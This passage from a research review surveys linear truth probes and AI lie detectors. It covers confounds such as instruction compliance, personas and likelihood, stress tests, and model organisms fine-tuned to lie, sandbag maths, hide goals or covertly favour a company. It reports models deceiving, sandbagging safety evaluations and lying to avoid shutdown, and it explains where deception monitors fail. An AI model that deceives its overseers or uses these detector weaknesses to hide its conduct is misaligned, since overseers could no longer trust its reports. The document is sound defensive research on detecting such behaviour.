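w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for variation unrelated to the label, which makes a better classifier. The correction shrinks as λ grows, until only the difference in means remains.

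The correction helps a probe detect truth, but it doesn't help when the probe's direction is added to an activation to intervene on the model. For example, suppose an activation is (t + n, n), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise. The best probe direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise. But truth affects only the first number, so adding (1, −1) to the activation would also change the second, producing a combination that may rarely occur in the model.

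Sadeghi and Becker compared probes for truthfulness and for positive reviews in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means, but the difference in means tended to work better for steering. At equal side effects, the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for the true answer 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did. Across ten layers in each model, directions closer to the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 cases.

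A successful intervention along one direction doesn't validate a probe that uses another, even if both directions come from the same data. The difference in means also includes any confound in the training data, such as association, so the model may be responding to the confound when its activations are shifted along that direction.

Probes and steering directions also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred both using a linear map fitted to neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases. Successful transfer is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth rather than association, because models trained on similar text should also learn similar associations.

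Ying and colleagues found a related gap between detection and control. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions and measured the change in its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, in log probability. Most of the domain-specific directions increased this preference, by 0.05 on average, while their general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were small and mostly strengthened correct answers the model already favoured. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

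### Truth in context

Steering a true-or-false answer tests a direction's effect on a single label. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether the direction also affects inference from one statement to another. They placed a premise before a hypothesis and described the premise as either correct or incorrect. For example, the premise might be that a picture shows four children playing in water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet.

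The picture descriptions help separate truth from association because the model can't see the pictures and can learn whether a premise is correct only from the prompt. If the prompt describes "four children are playing in some water" as incorrect, the premise still mentions children and water but no longer supports the hypothesis that the children are wet. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe gave such hypotheses an average probability of 0.51 without a premise, 0.93 after a supporting premise described as correct, and 0.77 when the premise was described as incorrect. The probe responded more to what the premise mentioned than to whether the prompt described it as correct. Its training may have encouraged this, because all the premises in its training data were described as correct.

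A premise of random characters also shifted the scores of probes trained without premises, often about as much as a relevant premise did. Random characters have no associations with the hypothesis, so this weakness is separate from sensitivity to association. Training with premises reduced the effect of random characters to roughly half that of a relevant premise.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the premise's activations in Llama-2-13B without changing the text. They shifted the activations of premises described as correct towards falsehood and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the probability of hypotheses that contradicted it rose. Both would have fallen if the shift had simply carried over from one sentence to the next, so the model must have combined the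 altered signal with the relationship between the two statements. This is better evidence that the signal plays a role in inference than a changed true-or-false label would be. However, the premises and hypotheses still shared related words, so the signal could be a mixture of truth and association, and most of the hypothesis's score did not depend on it.

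## Evidence from lie detectors tested against confounds

Most lie detectors learn from a model's activations under two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The instruction correlates with the label, so a detector may respond to the instruction, or to another of its effects, without detecting lies.

### Training an honesty probe

The most common design builds on Zou and colleagues' honesty direction, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned into a supervised detector in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The experimenter inserts the same simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, as the model's reply in two conversations. In one, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. In the other,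 it tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression to predict from the reply's activations which instruction came before it.

The experimenter leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. The remaining text, "The blue whale is the", could still begin a true or a false statement, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. Only the instruction differs between the two conversations, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting an intention to deceive, the role of a deceptive person, or a trace of the word "deceptive" in the prompt. We can't tell from the training data which of these the probe has learned.

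Two other designs use answers that are actually honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Alan Cooney and colleagues (2026) tell a model to be honest or deceptive, ask it where a city is, and then ask "Did you lie?" Their probe uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply, on the theory that a lie becomes more prominent when the model has to assess it.

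The instruction still predicts the label in these designs as long as the model obeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how closely the two agree. Suppose half the examples come from each instruction, and the model lies at a rate of d₁ when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then match in this share of the examples:

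½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Suppose a model lies 2% of the time when instructed to be honest and 90% of the time when instructed to deceive. If the test data contains equal numbers of responses to each instruction, a probe that detects only the instruction will have an accuracy of ½(0.98 + 0.90) = 0.94 at detecting lies. If the model always obeys, that probe's accuracy is 1, and the data can't be used to distinguish it from a probe that detects lies.

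Early results for these probes looked very good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from the training data, including a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). These situations have little in common with statements about whales, so the probes must detect something fairly general. However, they may be detecting the setting of the answer, such as a conversation in which deception is a topic, rather than deception itself.

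### How much the wording of the instruction matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements.

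The small effect of the facts supports the second half of that conclusion, but the large effect of the instructions is harder to reconcile with the first half. A detector of deceptive intent in general shouldn't depend so heavily on how the experimenter words the prompt. The large effect could equally come from probes that learn whatever distinguishes one particular prompt from the other.

On ten datasets of Gemma's own answers, probes trained with the default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The worst result was 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when they have no reason to lie. A pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, which is an upper limit because the researchers picked the pairs after seeing the results.

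Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore differed clearly between honest and deceptive answers, and the default probes mostly missed the difference. But probes trained this way can rely on cues specific to their dataset, so these scores don't show that the activations contain a general signal of lying.

### Falsehoods told in character

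A model may state a falsehood because it is playing a character who believes it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues, uses such answers to test detectors when the instruction no longer reveals the label. The researchers prepared system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a chemist who believes in phlogiston, a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts describe the character but don't dictate answers.

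Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and gave a clearly wrong answer in character. One researcher then checked the remaining answers by hand.

The first test presented each answer after the prompt that had produced it. Most existing probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama, but a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the persona prompt. Likelihood also helped distinguish the answers, since the true one was more probable in 83% of the pairs.

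The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, after the prompt for "a staunch conspiracy theorist", the reply is either the assistant's statement that the Moon landing was real or the character's claim that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The prompt no longer predicts the label, and the other cues now work against the probe, because the false answer is more probable and follows the instruction more closely.

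In Llama, the follow-up probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and the AUROC of the probe trained on opposed instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. When both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, the same two probes scored 0.991 and 0.819. This suggests that the drops did not occur simply because the model had not written the answers under the prompt they followed.

### Does a persona change what the model holds true?

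Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood told in character as a lie because it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. That label would be wrong if the persona changed what the model represents as true. In that case, a probe that did not flag a flat-earther persona's claims as lies would be correct.

In a role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures barely moved truth-probe scores for the figures' false beliefs towards those of true statements. Neither system prompts nor biographical examples in the context moved the scores much further. A more thorough method, which trains the character's voice and worldview into the model, moved them 12% of the way from the scores of false statements to those of true ones.

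Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The largest shift, 0.28, occurred in a model with this problem, for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

The models' behaviour followed a similar pattern. When challenged with "Are you sure?", models fine-tuned on answers in character defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. After the more thorough character training, they did so 62% of the time. For individual statements, the probe score also correlated weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the statement.

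A persona that comes only from a prompt therefore seems to change mainly what the model writes, which supports counting its falsehoods as lies. The probe results alone would be somewhat circular evidence, since truth probes are among the detectors being tested, but the models also readily retracted the claims, which is independent evidence. This conclusion may not extend to every prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that a system prompt asserting a false claim could reverse truth probes, whereas the persona prompts in the stress test don't state the false claims.

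### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

To find out why probes failed on the personas, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets that pair the true answer with the opposite of a suspected confound.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model has to say whether 11 is a prime number. The false answer is more probable than the true one in every example. Each question comes with a "factual assessment" giving the correct answer, which weakens the test because a probe could succeed by comparing the reply with the prompt.

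In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, not 42. According to the prompt, the reply may agree or disagree with her belief. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs would score 13 higher than 42.

Some prompts in the compliance test contain a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and require the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so bracket shape alone doesn't help a probe separate true replies from false ones.

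The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten probes in Llama 3.3 70B. The first two columns show results for the persona answers after their original prompts and after a shared persona prompt.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
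| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe that the researchers designed. The other nine probes had an average AUROC of 0.75 on the likelihood test and 0.22 on the compliance test. Only one of them scored below 0.5 on likelihood, but eight did on compliance. The exception on compliance, a probe fitted to the answers "Yes" and "No" to the single question "Are you being deceptive?", ranked every pair in the wrong order on the persona-belief test.

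Gemma 3 shows the same contrast, with seven of the nine probes scoring below 0.5 on compliance and two on likelihood. In Gemma 4, four score below 0.5 on compliance and three on likelihood, so the evidence that compliance matters more than likelihood comes mainly from the other two models.

A reply with the wrong brackets is presumably improbable, so the compliance test also partly sets truth against likelihood. But improbability can't be the whole explanation, because the follow-up probe and the probe trained on facts in a chat both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and still failed the compliance test.

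Some probes may have learned compliance from their training data. In the chat version of the facts, for example, the user asks the model to state a fact, so only a true statement complies. But another probe was trained on the same facts as plain text, with no instruction to obey, and its AUROC on the compliance test was only 0.070. This probe's failure must come partly from how Llama represents truth and compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to be honest, so a model may represent dishonesty as one kind of rule violation. Alternatively, the probe may detect whether a reply is acceptable overall, and "(13)" is a bad reply to someone who asked for square brackets.

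A probe can fail the compliance test and still do well on the personas. One trained on DolusChat, a large set of truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, scored 0.901 with shared personas and 0.032 on compliance. Across the nine probes, the rank correlation between these two scores is about −0.2. Each test is a poor guide to the other, evidently because obeying a rule about brackets is too different from staying in character.

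### Training on answers that break instructions

The new probe provides better evidence that compliance contributes to the failures on personas. Its training data have three equally weighted parts. The first contains affirmative statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and the second contains negated ones, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". In the third, a system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as true, although it violates the instruction.

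In this third part, the models assigned more than 99% probability to the obedient false answer. Compliance and likelihood are therefore both opposed to truth there, but tend to align with it in the other two parts. A probe that relied on either would gain accuracy on some of the data and lose it on the rest. Negated statements similarly remove the advantage of relying on association.

Von Klinski and colleagues also built the probe in stages, starting from the truth probe trained on plain text. The figures are again for Llama.

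| Version of the probe | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, read at the end of the reply | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With answers that break instructions | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Only the last step solved the compliance problem, and it also raised the persona score from 0.885 to 0.976. Adding chemical symbols as a topic doesn't explain the improvement, because a version limited to cities and translations reached 0.975.

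The second row shows that compliance does not explain most of the plain truth probe's failure on personas. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's reply, instead of at the last word, raised the AUROC by 0.29. The choice of layer may matter too. Von Klinski and colleagues used layer 18 for the plain probe. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat, using the same model. Their probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but reached 0.92 at layer 56. A low score in a stress test can come from reading the activations at the wrong token or layer.

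The researchers acknowledge that the new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.976 with shared personas is more impressive, since the training data contained no personas. Across all three models, with original and shared prompts, the new probe was the only one that never scored below 0.900.

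Other confounds seem to remain. In Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with shared personas, so something other than the three tested confounders must have reversed its ranking. The new probe also has weaknesses. In Gemma 3, it scored 0.900 with shared personas, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934, and its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693.

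### When the true answer is also the expected answer

Jayabahu isolates the problem with a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. Every question uses a new letter code for 0 and 1, so the letter the model is about to produce doesn't reveal the bit.

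Let t be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and define e the same way for the answer the game prescribes. Then e = t with allies and e = −t with rivals. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies has exactly the same training labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The algebra is the same as for negated statements, with the rival in place of "not" and the prescribed answer in place of association.

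When truth and the prescribed answer are rivals, their labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. Suppose two conversations with a truth label of 1 score 3 and 1, and two with a truth label of 0 score 2 and 0. Of the four pairs that take one conversation from each group, the probe ranks three correctly for truth, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Swapping the labels reverses which pairs count as correct, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.25. A probe with a truth AUROC near 0 therefore has an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

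Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the final layer. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

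The system prompt states the bit, so the second probe may just be reading a copy of it from the prompt. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation of the result. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 of a Gemma model and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. This difference is evidence against the simplest form of copying, but none of the models lied reliably in the harder version.

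The second probe also had the advantage of about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The comparison therefore shows that the truth was still readable, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. There may also be no labelled lies to train a monitor on if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

Perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet probes trained on these models' conversations with allies still distinguished the bit's two values fairly well in conversations with rivals, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. The inverted probes may follow the answer the model is about to give, which in these two models was unrelated to the truth when they spoke to rivals. Jayabahu reports no comparison that would settle this.

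Testing a probe on more honest conversations doesn't reveal whether it will work on other conversations. Jayabahu varied the instructions given to Llama 3.1 8B and trained one probe on a reference version and another on each variant. For one variant, both probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals instead, the probe trained on that variant had an AUROC of 0.080, while the reference probe had 0.986. Retraining a probe for each condition can therefore create apparent differences in the model's honesty that come from the probe.

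Jayabahu's argument shows only that a score below chance is not by itself evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies, such as the score of 0.374 on MASK.

### Harmless text, new styles and other models

A probe that responds to an answer's setting should raise false alarms when the setting resembles deception but nobody is deceived. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two probes for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked the model for sarcastic remarks, and had it play "wrong answers only" and recite a lying character's line as an actor in rehearsal. Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of these answers as deceptive.

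The probes flagged fewer than 36% of replies in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story. The recited lines and the translations both came from deceptive answers in the role-play data, so deceptive content alone did not trigger the probes. The setting seems to have mattered more. Alternatively, harmless wording may have lowered the scores, because Gupta and colleagues averaged them over the whole reply, and the model often added a comment about its translation.

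The same probe result can count as a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in another, because studies label false statements made in character differently. Gupta and colleagues treat a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest, because they come from the character's limited knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues treat a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, and the probe trained on opposed instructions flagged 4%. The second probe did better by Gupta and colleagues' labeling, but would have done worse by von Klinski and colleagues'. Sarcasm raises a similar problem, since a truth probe should flag a sarcastic falsehood, which the model represents as false, but an honesty probe should not.

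Writing style is another confound. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not encountered. This suggests that the original training data were too narrow, and that the models represented the difference between honest and deceptive text in other styles too.

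Kumar also checked whether the probes only measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. This result fits the finding that few probes fail on likelihood alone, although entropy is different from the likelihood of a particular answer.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a partial explanation for such failures. It found that the directions a probe weights most tend to encode surface features of its training data, while the directions that transfer encode the contrast more abstractly. Keeping the more abstract directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, found that each of the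 five linear probes it tested was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Detectors that see only text can learn to recognise which model wrote it. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings to recognise sandbagging. They caught 89% of sandbagging cases when different models had written the honest and deceptive texts, but only 2% when the same model had written both. The classifiers could also tell apart honest texts by two different models, so they had learned to recognise the writer.

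These classifiers did not use activations, but an activation probe could have the same problem if its honest examples are the model's own words and its lies come from another writer. The probe might then detect unfamiliar phrasing rather than dishonesty. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by having the same model write both the honest and the dishonest answers.

### Is association one of the inherited confounds?

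Honesty probes are most clearly confounded by compliance with an instruction, the role or setting in which the model answers, and the style of the text. Likelihood also affects some probes, particularly the one trained on opposed instructions. Association between the words of a statement is not a confound in that design, because the same statement appears under both instructions.

The follow-up design offers less protection against the association confound. A model that has to lie about a city may answer that Paris is in Japan, so its lies will usually contain weaker associations than its honest answers. The probe is applied to the activation at the later "Yes" or "No", but that activation can carry information from the earlier answer. The same problem could affect any probe trained on lies about well-known facts. Von Klinski and colleagues trained probes on labelled facts that include negated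 statements. With these included, association alone no longer predicts the label, but association combined with the presence of "not" still could.

None of the three confounder tests reverses association. The numbers 7, 6 and 42 surely occur together more often than 7, 6 and 13, so a probe that measured association would do well on the persona-belief test. It should also score 13 above 11 as the sum of 7 and 6, regardless of the brackets. The low scores on the compliance test therefore can't come from association, but a probe with a perfect score on these tests could still be measuring it.

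The persona questions come closer to a real test because many of the falsehoods are familiar. "Moon landing" often appears in text with "faked", and "burning" with "phlogiston". A probe that relied mainly on association should have done poorly on such claims, but with shared prompts in Llama, the new probe scored 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist and 0.985 for the phlogiston chemist.

The probe's lowest scores in Llama were for the two characters from Harry Potter and *Star Trek*, at 0.892 and 0.894. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively that the model's facts about them have become entangled with its facts about the real world. Association could be part of that entanglement. Testing this would require comparing the probe's errors with how often the words in each false answer occur together in the training text, which the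 study did not do.

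## Evidence from models that were trained or chose to lie

In most of the lies discussed so far, a prompt told the model to lie or gave it a character to play. Safety researchers worry more about a model that develops a goal in training and hides it without being asked to. They have few real examples of this, so they train models to hide something, or give models a reason to lie and see whether they do.

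### Why prompted lies are a weak test

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a prompted falsehood is a lie. One is that the falsehood may be a reflex. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only that response, without representing the answers as false.

The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. When a MASK prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and the President asked about a breach, the model wrote stage directions between the lines of dialogue. The prompt may instead change what the model believes. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini usually kept to that identity under questioning, but it almost always dropped the MASK roles when asked to. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore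 have been sincere, in which case a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't remove the problem, because the training directly shapes what the model says, not what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. A better test therefore needs separate evidence that the model believes its statement is false in the context where it makes it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that this requirement is partly circular. Anyone who can show that the model believes its statement is false has already detected the lie by some method, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect.

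### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then made 13 of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these organisms invent citations on AI safety, some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and some treat the user as a woman or as a man while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

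To train each organism, the researchers described the secret in a system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers. Another model made small edits to these outputs. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the edited outputs. The organisms learned to mention the secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers.

For the lie-detection test, Cooney and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. A model could have learned to imitate such reasoning, so they also used new tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar marks the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 organisms assumed the gender they had been trained on in 78% of these cases, and the Qwen 3.5 organisms in 60%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths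 questions. By comparison, an earlier organism trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

### Prompted lies against trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first two were the probe trained on opposed instructions and their own follow-up probe, in linear or small nonlinear form. The third classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, which are put to it after the suspected lie. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is given the written reasoning and the answer.

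The first tests used prompted lies about trivia that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. On the models trained to lie, performance fell sharply for every detector that did not read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
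|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on opposed instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians. The prompted lies come from the models that the organisms were built from.

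The probe trained on opposed instructions matched the follow-up probe's AUROC on trained lies, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Although it still ranked many lies above honest answers, its cut-off, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, no longer separated the two. In an earlier case, Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study, and the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73%.

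The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that their checks favour this detector, because they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. The result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on models that don't write down what they are hiding.

They also gave the system prompt about the user's gender to the original Qwen 3.5 27B, without fine-tuning. The probe trained on opposed instructions and the detector with unrelated questions were already near chance on this model, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason those two failed on this secret. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the gender organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning.

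### Better results on the same organisms

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly made by adding a follow-up question to existing conversations. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up could each be truthful or false, so a conversation that contained deception did not always end with a deceptive reply. Their main probe for the organisms was a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens, not a linear probe.

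The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for the maths organism. Cooney and colleagues' probes had a median of 0.75, but the two studies used different training data and different types of probe, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. The probe also wasn't clearly necessary, since the probability the model gave to admitting rather than denying a lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

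In one test, two organisms each denied having a particular hidden goal that only one had. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Word association can't easily explain this, because the two denials had essentially the same wording. However, fine-tuning had made the goal a frequent topic for the organism that had it, so the probe could have responded to familiarity with the goal rather than to lying.

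The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves is some evidence against that explanation. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, although the same network had learned about Bird Labs in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users does not "believe" it has the goal.

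They explain the poor result on the maths organism in a similar way: when someone merely asks, it may not believe that it underperforms. After they added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The example may have activated the belief, but it also gave the probe text to compare with the denial. The organism's reasoning on new maths questions doesn't settle the matter, since a model can act on a secret while doing maths and still lack an accurate belief about itself when questioned.

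### Failure across kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of honest and dishonest answers that includes both lies models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings, especially where the transcript alone was not enough to identify the lie.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used Liars' Bench to train small neural-network probes on answers from models instructed to deceive. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new answers of this kind but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. In one of these, where the model picks a wrong answer after the user states a harmful purpose, the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.49. More training data tended to make transfer slightly worse, as one would expect if the probes were learning features of the instruction to deceive.

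Labelling errors may account for some of the failure in the harmful-purpose setting. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues flagged the answer key as possibly wrong for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. But even if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on the original labels.

Another possible cause is that many detectors learn from lies that the tested model did not write. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, tested this by collecting lies that models wrote themselves (on-policy lies) in 12 settings. Models contradicted facts they had stated under neutral questioning, agreed with mistaken users, or chose bad chess moves because a high rating would lead to their shutdown. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript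 and answer whether it contained a lie. These detectors are whole fine-tuned models, not linear probes, so their results don't show how well a direction in activation space would transfer.

The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the kinds left out, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it. A detector trained on lies denying one kind of ability transferred to the chess lies, which also involve pretending to be unable to do something, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. On-policy data therefore did not prevent the detectors from learning features specific to each setting.

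The labels were also uncertain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. In one setting, the model chose a wrong option marked with a star, then gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues note that the part of the model that wrote the justification may have had no access to the real cause of the choice. If so, the justification was wrong but not a lie.

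### What a detector can learn without reading beliefs

EleutherAI's account of the July 2026 competition shows that a detector can score well by checking facts. The organisers tested entries on three families of models, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The organisers' three baseline probes had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.71 on the harder of two validation sets. EleutherAI's best text-only method, in which a small language model answered each question itself and then checked the tested model's claims, had an average AUROC of 0.926 over both sets. Adding information from inside the tested model raised the average only to 0.945.

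EleutherAI then built a test in which the reply's text gave no clue to whether it was true. Gemma 3 27B had consistently answered 60 trivia questions correctly and another 60 incorrectly. The researchers paired all 120 questions with the same reply, which said the model did not know the answer. Three language models acting as judges still distinguished false denials from true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because different models tend to know the same things.

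An activation probe could also recognise well-known questions, so a high score on lies about familiar facts doesn't show that a detector is detecting what the tested model believes. Secrets such as a hidden goal are a better test because a judge can't look them up.

### Lies that nobody requested

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies told on instruction with lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told when a scenario merely gave it a reason to deceive. Every system prompt stated the relevant fact, so a lie contradicted information the model had just read. Luikham labeled the instructed examples according to the instruction and the spontaneous ones according to another model's assessment of the reply.

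| Training data of the probe | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
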